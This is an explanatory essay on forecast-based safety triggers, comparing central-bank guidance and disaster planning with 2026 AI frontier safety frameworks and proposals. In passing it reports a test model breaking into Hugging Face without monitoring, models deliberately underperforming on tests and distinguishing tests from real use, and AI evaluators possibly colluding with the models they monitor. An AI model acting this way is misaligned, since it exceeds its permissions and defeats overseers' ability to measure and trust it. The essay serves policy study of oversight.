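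The promise can't explain the whole delay. The Bank of England, which had given less binding guidance in 2020, raised its rate only three months before the Federal Reserve, and the European Central Bank waited four months longer than the Federal Reserve. All three had forecast that inflation would soon fall. The British comparison suggests that the promise delayed the Federal Reserve by a few months at most, although stronger demand in the United States gave it more reason to act early.

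Keeping the escape clause of 2012, which depended on forecasts, would not have helped the Federal Reserve in 2021. The clause applied if projected inflation one to two years ahead was above 2.5%. In December 2021, with inflation at 7%, the typical Federal Reserve official projected 2.3% for 2023. One reason the projection was so low is that each official assumes the policy they consider appropriate, as Yellen had explained in 2014. Officials who expect to set the right policy will usually forecast that inflation will return to its target, so a clause based on their forecasts will hardly ever apply.

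The Bank of England avoided this problem in August 2013 by projecting inflation assuming its interest rate stayed at 0.5%. An escape clause needs this kind of projection because it shows what will happen if the bank keeps its promise. Such a clause would still have failed in 2021 if the forecasters had expected inflation to fade by itself. A separate clause based on measured inflation, such as a year-on-year rate above 4%, would have been triggered that spring, though it would also be triggered by some temporary surges. The best response to such a signal is a prompt review.

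Australia had a more obvious failure. In early 2021 its central bank said it did not expect to raise its interest rate before 2024, and it was buying bonds to hold the yield on government debt due in April 2024 at 0.1%. After a high inflation figure that October, investors stopped believing the bank and yields jumped. The bank gave up the bond target within days and raised its rate in May 2022. Its governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to people who had borrowed money because of what the bank had said. The bank had formally promised only to wait for inflation to return sustainably to its target range, and 2024 was a forecast, but borrowers remembered the date, as they had in Britain.

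### The framework of 2025 and current practice

The Federal Reserve revised its framework again in August 2025. It dropped the plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later, and it removed the word "shortfalls". The Fed still accepts that employment can sometimes exceed its estimated maximum without causing inflation. But officials could again raise rates because of a forecast. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said when he announced the new framework that pre-emptive action would probably be justified if a tight labour market or anything else threatened price stability.

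The 2025 framework contains no numerical threshold for unemployment and no promise to wait for observed results. By the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve was saying only that it would consider new data, the outlook and the balance of risks before changing its rate. Its officials' projections give the public a rough idea of what to expect, but do not bind the committee.

The Bank of England also keeps its options open. It used no fixed threshold for its November 2026 decision, which rested largely on a forecast. The scenarios it has published since the Bernanke review commit it to less than a promise would, but they are more informative than a single forecast because people can see in advance what sort of news would change the Bank's mind. *Post-Pandemic Global Inflation, Disinflation, and Central Bank Policy Responses* (Clarida, 2025) considers the use of scenarios and ways to make promises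 about interest rates more robust.

### Designs that have held up

Describing a threshold as a prompt for review worked in 2014, when unemployment stopped being a good guide to inflation. But officials face pressure during the review that an automatic trigger would have spared them. Central banks limit this pressure by meeting on fixed dates and publishing a decision each time, even when they do nothing. A health ministry or a county that adopted review thresholds would need a similar deadline, or it could go on reviewing until it was too late to act.

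*Escape clauses stated in advance* work best when outsiders can check whether they apply. The British knockouts of 2013 specified a figure, a period and, in one case, a different committee to make the judgement. The American clause of 2020 specified none of these, and it did not lead the Federal Reserve to act earlier. Vague clauses are also risky, by Barro and Gordon's argument, because if the public can't tell a justified exception from a broken promise, it has to treat them alike. The institution then either loses credibility or keeps a promise it should abandon.

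No clause will cover everything, so officials will sometimes have to override a trigger for unforeseen reasons. *Published reasons* make this less damaging. Before unemployment reached the threshold, Yellen explained why it had stopped being useful, and Kocherlakota published his objections two days after the vote. Officials should also have to explain themselves when they stick to a trigger after circumstances have plainly changed. In 2021 the Federal Reserve could say it was keeping its promise without having to explain why the promise still made sense with inflation at 5%.

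## How AI safety rules and proposals use forecasts now

The main AI safety rules in force in December 2026 still rely mostly on tests of existing models. When they use forecasts, they usually do so to plan safeguards or to decide how early a test should trigger a warning. Some 2026 proposals would give forecasts a larger role or borrow triggers from other fields.

### Timeline estimates in the EU

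The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and use it to show that they comply. If they sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

Each company that signs writes a safety framework that sets *tiers* of model capability for the main risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary for the EU, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in tier 2 can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in tier 3 can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

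The company also has to estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its models has reached. For example, if its best model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks, it estimates when it will have one in tier 3. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 30% chance by next June and a 70% chance by next December. The company has to justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

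The framework also describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so a reader can compare the estimated date with the time those safeguards take to build. But the date itself triggers no safeguard. If the estimate moved from two years away to six months away, the company would have to update its framework, but the new date alone would not oblige it to start building anything. The Code uses predictions in other places too:

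| What the company has to predict | What follows |
|---|---|
| When it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far | It records the estimate in its framework |
| How it will develop and use its models over the next 12 months | It checks that the framework will still be adequate |
| How much a model may improve after testing | It allows for this in its safety margin |
| That a change in a model will undermine the case for its safety | It updates its report on that model |
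| That a model's risks will soon be unacceptable | It takes measures to keep them acceptable before going further |

The duty to act on risks that will soon be unacceptable comes closest to a forecast trigger. It applies when the company can reasonably foresee the problem, and it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again. The Code doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" as a probability or "soon" as a number of months. The company makes the judgement, and the EU's AI Office can question it.

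Companies may base their timeline estimates partly on forecasts they produce together. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office, discussed pooling forecasts across the industry. The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July meeting on other subjects, including "marginal-risk" clauses. These let a developer go ahead with a more capable model because competitors are already deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

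The AI Office receives each framework in full within five business days of its approval. The public may get only a summary, and OpenAI's summary contains no timeline estimates, so outsiders can't check later whether the company's estimates were right.

### How a safety margin works

A *safety margin*, or buffer, is the gap between the test result that prompts action and the level of capability that would be dangerous. Developers test their models at intervals, and a model that passes one test could become dangerous before the next, so they set the threshold for action below the dangerous level. Austin locked down while it still had empty hospital beds for the same reason.

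In its first safety policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned to test its models again after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, with a sixfold buffer. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both the computing power and the efficiency multiplies effective compute by nine.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but its next test would come at 396 at the latest, well short of 600. Without a buffer, a model tested at 599 units would pass and could reach almost 2,400 before its next test.

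The margin also has to leave the developer time to respond. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it goes from 396 to 600 units in a little over two months. If progress doubles in speed, so that two years' growth happens in one, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same increase takes just over one month. A margin fixed in effective compute therefore leaves less time as progress speeds up.

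Setting the alarm requires predicting how a model with a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute would score on the test. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

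### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the treatment of future progress changed:

| Version | Allowance for future progress | Commitment on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A sixfold buffer | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready before the next level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Informal estimates of how models will improve, and a case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
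| 3.0, February 2026 | Judgement, explained in regular Risk Reports | Carry out the company's own plans, and delay in certain competitive situations |

Version 2.0 also let a model accumulate six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The longer interval gave models more time to improve between assessments, and Anthropic gave up its numerical buffer at the same time.

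*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's original promise to pause. Anthropic weakened that promise in version 3.0 because it thought that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, by letting developers with weaker protections set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to do alone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

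The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports and decide whether to go ahead. If the case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

The latest published version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It still has thresholds, and the one for automating AI research can depend on a forecast. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automation is a plausible cause, and if the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not count, even if it would be much slower without AI tools, and admitted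 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's promise to delay also depends on forecasts. It applies if Anthropic has built, or will "imminently" build, a model that crosses this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that the model's catastrophic risks were contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

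### Google's alert thresholds

Google keeps a safety margin but gives it no fixed size. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Google sets an *alert threshold* below each level, meant to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If models start to improve faster, Google can test them more often or move the threshold.

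When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans would focus on safeguards against misuse or theft of the model. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. It may also wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always tell in advance which ones will be appropriate.

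The April version added "tracked capability levels" for less severe but still significant risks, with safeguards proportionate to those risks. The tracked levels are somewhat like the middle level Mogi wanted for earthquakes.

### OpenAI's response to uncertain tests

OpenAI has relied more on caution about what a model can already do than on predictions of what later models will do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In its newer governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not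 rule this out, even without direct evidence.

In August 2026 OpenAI took precautions with Astra, a model it had not yet released, before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal activities, tightened security and expanded its tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, so acting before it was certain had gained the company 25 days.

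OpenAI had been less cautious with another unreleased model, which it tested without monitoring. During testing, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI had relied on an incorrect informal forecast of the model's abilities.

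OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as an earlier one called Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Because the rule covers all such training, nobody has to predict which of these models will be dangerous.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by stage, from research to staff use to public release.

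*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for limits that would apply to all developers. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold using *perplexity*, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and other tests. It has not proposed a figure for the threshold.

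### Designs borrowed from other fields

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adapts the rules that require banks to hold capital. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would let predicted probabilities of disaster trigger regulation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a register of response plans, drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness.

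| Proposal | What it measures or forecasts | What that triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* | Growth in capability, hours of adversarial testing and robustness of alignment | Stronger safeguards inside the company | Set in advance, then automatic |
| Abaluck | The probability of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months | Oversight or a pause | A government agency or its contractor |
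| Mengesha | Whatever thresholds each organisation names for a given scenario | The actions that organisation has promised | Each organisation, with a public authority reviewing the plans |

The ICML proposal would automatically require stronger safeguards from developers whose AI systems improved faster, much as banking rules require more capital for riskier assets. Under Basel III, the international rules drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis, banks need enough capital, meaning their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. With an 8% requirement, £100 million of loans needs £8 million of capital at full risk weight and £4 million at half weight. The proposal covers systems that companies use internally, including for their own research.

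The design's trigger uses measurements rather than a forecast. In a second part of the design, a government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches, and pass them to groups able to prepare defences. The reports are meant to reveal risks building up at several companies at once, which a review of one model could miss.

*Forecast probabilities.* Jason Abaluck's proposal comes closest to a true forecast trigger. An outside agency would run several AI systems, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability rose above a set level, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of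 resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck presents this as a way to set "speed limits" instead of banning AI development.

The forecasts have to be precise enough to settle a bet. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, by June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. The evaluators estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in a biological incident in which the model was a substantial factor.

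Such events are too rare to show whether the evaluators are accurate. Abaluck therefore proposes also testing them on more frequent outcomes, such as release dates, test scores and smaller security incidents, and comparing them with human forecasters. In Abaluck's analysis of recent results, the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters would supplement the evaluators until the models matched their accuracy.

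The evaluators might also collude with the models they monitor. To reduce this risk, Abaluck would use evaluators from different developers and not tell companies which ones monitor them. The evaluators would run on secure systems and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator, so that one company could not learn another's secrets.

Abaluck does not specify a trigger level. More than a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but a much lower chance might also justify a shutdown. The forecasts could show that action was needed but not which action would help, because that would require a separate forecast for each possible response.

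Isaak Mengesha proposes response plans that do not depend on an agreed forecast. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety controls at a biology laboratory. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps or conflicts before a crisis.

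The design borrows from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report threats within a set time, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which players stopped investing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know the exact threshold that would trigger it. Organisations that disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell one another what they would do if it began.

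To discourage empty promises, organisations could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Those with better plans could also get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Mengesha still expects resistance, because a company that publishes its triggers has less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

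## Where the comparison with AI fails

Central banks, storm forecasters and health agencies often do well to act on forecasts. AI developers and governments might therefore do well to strengthen safeguards when forecasters predict a dangerous capability, before any test has found it. The designs borrowed from banking and pandemic planning rest on this argument from analogy. It works only if AI resembles those fields in the respects that make forecasts useful there, which come down to six premises:

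- Forecasters have seen enough similar cases to know how often they are right.
- People agree on how to measure what they are forecasting.
- The forecaster neither causes the danger nor profits from a delayed response.
- The danger passes, and officials can then lift the warning.
- Losses are limited and recur, so average results can guide the choice of threshold.
- One authority can act for everyone at risk.

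Hurricane evacuation meets all six conditions fairly well, while AI has trouble with all of them. Monetary policy and public health fall short in places, since central banks influence the inflation they forecast and nobody can order the whole world to respond to a pandemic.

### A record of similar cases

Hurricane forecasters make a new prediction every six hours and can check it within days. Seismologists had no comparable record of checked predictions when Japan passed its Tokai law. People who forecast AI capability thresholds are closer to the seismologists' position. AI first reaches each threshold only once, so they cannot build such a record by predicting the same event repeatedly.

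The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed AI forecasts. In spring 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

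*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) drastically revised forecasts its authors had made less than three months earlier of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. Roughly, a company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

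The main reason was an estimate by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Something with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad, but nobody has 25 similar cases to test it against.

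A rule that started work on a safeguard once Kokotajlo's median date was within two years would not have triggered in August, when the date was about 28 months away. It would have triggered in November, with less than 14 months left.

Errors of this kind have mostly made forecasts of AI progress too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI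 published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

A forecast trigger that relied on any of these groups would therefore usually have gone off late. Moving every date earlier to correct for this would be risky, though, because some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later at about 75%.

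Disagreement over dates also matters more for some safeguards than for others. The methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Whichever date is right, work on a safeguard that takes two years to build should start at once, and work on one that takes a week can wait for a test. The disagreement matters for a safeguard that takes six months, which is already late if the earliest date is right but has about a year to spare if the latest is.

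Trends in measured ability have been steadier than the dates experts predict. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

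But the trend has sped up. METR (2026) found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of four months. Here is how much the horizon would grow at each rate:

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Error from using the wrong rate |
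|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | A factor of 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | A factor of 2.4 |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | A factor of 14 |

The trend gives a developer a fair idea of what to expect six months ahead, even if the rate is wrong, but very little idea of what to expect three years ahead. There can be surprises at short range too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on an index of general ability than an earlier trend had predicted. Still, six months is much longer than the few weeks for which COVID-19 forecasts were useful, and it would be enough notice for many software safeguards.

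### An agreed measure

Testers may disagree about what an AI model can do, whereas economists can agree on last month's inflation rate even when they disagree about its cause.

One difficulty is that AI models become too capable for the tests to measure precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March this looked much too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. But it had completed so much of the test that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test could not show whether there had been almost no progress in two and a half months or the forecast for December had already come true.

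Longer tasks help, but testers have to know how long they take people. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

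The choice of test tasks also matters. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although the same models do very well at coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But if horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress, so a threshold stated in hours could be reached that much earlier or later depending on which figure the developer used.

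Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip a model. Bengio and colleagues note that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step. A poor score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right prompt. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately done worse on tests.

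All this makes it hard to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after the fact. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires progress at twice the earlier rate. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The difference in dispute is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that disagreements like this can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations.

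Economists have similar problems. The Riksbank's board argued over which measure of inflation to use, and the Federal Reserve was badly wrong about the output gap for years. But economists have an official price index that everyone accepts as the measure for the inflation target. AI developers and regulators could agree on an index too, with fixed tasks, tools and computing budgets, and accept its flaws. They would have to replace it far more often than statisticians replace a price index, because it would have a maximum score that AI systems could reach.

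### The forecaster's interests

An AI developer makes the product whose dangers it is forecasting, and it may lose sales if the forecast calls for a delay. The National Hurricane Center has no such conflict of interest, because it loses nothing when a county evacuates.

Outsiders have had trouble checking developers' judgements. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed what an Anthropic report said about the risks of automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later METR estimated that such a speed-up was under way.

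For that later estimate, METR's staff saw confidential data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is sensible, since publishing the details could bring the danger closer, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement in a way that nobody has to trust a hurricane forecast.

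Developers sometimes benefit from forecasting an early date, because investors and customers like to hear that a powerful product is close. Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were slightly too early. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and 18. Their incentive would reverse if an early date obliged the company to pause, so their fairly good record so far may not show how accurate they would be once a forecast could cost them money.

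Central banks are a partial answer to this objection, because they too forecast something they influence. But elected politicians usually set their goal, they have no competitors who gain when they raise rates, and they publish forecasts that others can score. These conditions don't fully prevent wishful thinking, which Goodfriend and King suspected at the Riksbank. An AI developer has no public mandate or published record of forecasts, so it should probably not be the only judge of a forecast that could trigger restrictions on it. An outside forecaster would need the access METR had and some way to show the confidential evidence to a regulator.

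### When the danger stays

There may never be a time when AI safeguards can be lifted, because a capability remains available once developers know how to produce it. By contrast, people go home after a hurricane, Japan lifted its Nankai Trough advisory after a week, and a central bank can cut its rate when inflation falls.

The problem is greatest for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can still restrict or withdraw it if it turns out to be more dangerous than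 expected.

A false alarm about a hurricane makes the evacuation useless, but a safeguard that is ready for an AI capability expected in June 2027 is still useful if the capability arrives in June 2028. If the safeguard costs $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, being a year early wastes $10 million in upkeep, not the full $60 million. The Uganda Red Cross similarly counted its chlorine tablets as a success if the flood came at any time while they lasted.

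Acting early works only for safeguards that will still be useful when the capability arrives. A developer that pauses for a year too soon doesn't get the year back. Forecasters might also never have to admit a false alarm, because they can always say that the capability is late unless their forecast gave a date and a probability.

A capability can also become less dangerous without going away. Once Firefox users install the repaired version, an attack on the old one no longer works against them. Officials could therefore decide in advance to lift a precaution once defences have improved. For example, they could keep a model restricted until the makers of the most important software have had time to fix the flaws it can find. Someone would still have to check that the repairs had reached users.

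### Losses that don't average out

An aid agency can judge a drought trigger by its results, even if that takes 20 years, because it can survive the droughts the trigger misses and learn from them. Some of the disasters that AI developers worry about would be permanent, so developers could not recover from a miss and use it to improve their safeguards.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could delay a model for three months to finish a safeguard, at a cost of $2 billion. The safeguard would fully prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage a year. Two forecasters, whom the developer trusts equally, put the chance of this disaster at 0.01% and 3%. If society repairs the damage after one year, the loss is $100 billion. If society never repairs the damage, and each future year counts 2% less than the one before, the loss is about $5,000 billion.

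| | Repaired after a year | Never repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 2% | 0.04% |
| Average harm prevented if the 0.01% forecast is right | $0.01bn | $0.5bn |
| Average harm prevented if the 3% forecast is right | $3bn | $150bn |
| Average harm prevented if each is equally likely to be right | $1.5bn | $75bn |
| Better choice | Release | Delay |

If the damage is temporary, the developer should delay only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the higher forecast is right. If the damage is permanent, the developer should delay unless it is about 99% sure that the lower forecast is right. In that case a rough estimate of the probability is enough, because the higher forecast accounts for most of the average even when it is probably wrong.

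A $300 million test that showed which forecaster was right would still be worthwhile. After subtracting its cost, it would save about $200 million on average in the first case and $450 million in the second. But the developer has to run it before the release, because an open-weight developer that learns the answer afterwards can't act on it.

As with any precaution against a huge loss, the answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody can check, here the 3%. Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped find a treatment three months sooner, some patients will die before it arrives. The $2 billion is the only allowance for this harm in the example, and someone who expects AI to save many lives would set that figure far higher.

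Many harms from AI are neither permanent nor rare. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that people use it for fraud and blackmail. Officials can count these incidents, estimate the damage and adjust their threshold for acting, much as a highways department decides when to grit the roads. The comparison with other fields fails for the worst disasters, because frequent small incidents are a poor guide to them.

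### Rivals who carry on

A county's evacuation order covers everyone on its coast, but when one AI developer delays a model, its rivals can carry on. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem between countries, which may be unwilling to slow their own developers if they think others won't.

In the example of the permanent disaster, the developer assumed that its delay would prevent the whole loss. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway in 49 cases out of 50, the delay prevents only $100 billion on average, a fiftieth of the loss, and the threshold rises from 0.04% back to 2%. The average forecast of 1.5% is below that threshold, so the developer should release. For a similar reason, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone.

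Each rival can reason in the same way, and the result is bad for all of them. If five developers each paid $2 billion to delay together, they would spend $10 billion to prevent an average of $75 billion of harm, but none has a reason to delay alone. Even an accurate forecast can't solve this, because the developers may all believe it and still not act.

The difficulty of getting rivals to agree applies mainly to pauses. A developer that protects its model's weights from thieves, or monitors what the model does during training, reduces the harm from that model whatever its rivals do.

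There may also be fewer authorities to bring together than in a pandemic. US companies and institutions produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024, and Chinese ones 24.2%, according to Bengio and colleagues' report. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022, and China about 10%. One government could therefore slow much of the most advanced work, and two could slow most of it. An agreement is therefore possible but not necessarily likely, since these two governments have the most to lose if the other cheats.

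### Where AI is easier

In some ways AI developers are better placed than storm forecasters, because they decide when to start training a model, how much computing power to use and when to release it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that September that the company had met the goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a date is partly a forecast and partly a plan, which regulators can ask to see and the company can change. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

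Developers can also test a model before its training is complete. In experiments with small models, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that an internal change came before a particular ability, which appeared at about 1.19 times the training step of that change. If the change occurred at step 10,000, the ability would appear at about step 11,900. Across four evaluations, the actual time fell within the forecast range in 39 of 40 cases, and there were no false alarms in 33 training runs designed so that the ability would not appear. The method requires knowing which internal change precedes each ability, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models. It would also give days or weeks of notice, which is enough to stop a training run but not to build a secure data centre.

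A developer's most important advantage is being able to wait. A county loses six hours of evacuation time if it waits for another forecast, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability can keep the model unreleased until the safeguard is ready. An observed trigger can therefore work for AI in cases where it would be useless for a hurricane. Waiting loses the developer sales and possibly its lead over rivals. Forecasts are most useful when a developer can't wait or would lose too much by waiting, as with safeguards that take years to build.

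Waiting to release a model doesn't remove every danger. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. A model can also become more capable after its last test, because users can give it better tools or more computing power for each answer.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evidence dilemma to a difference in speed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and a major law usually takes years. Scientists can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and the developers who know most about it keep much of what they know private. Policymakers may therefore have to decide before the evidence is clear.

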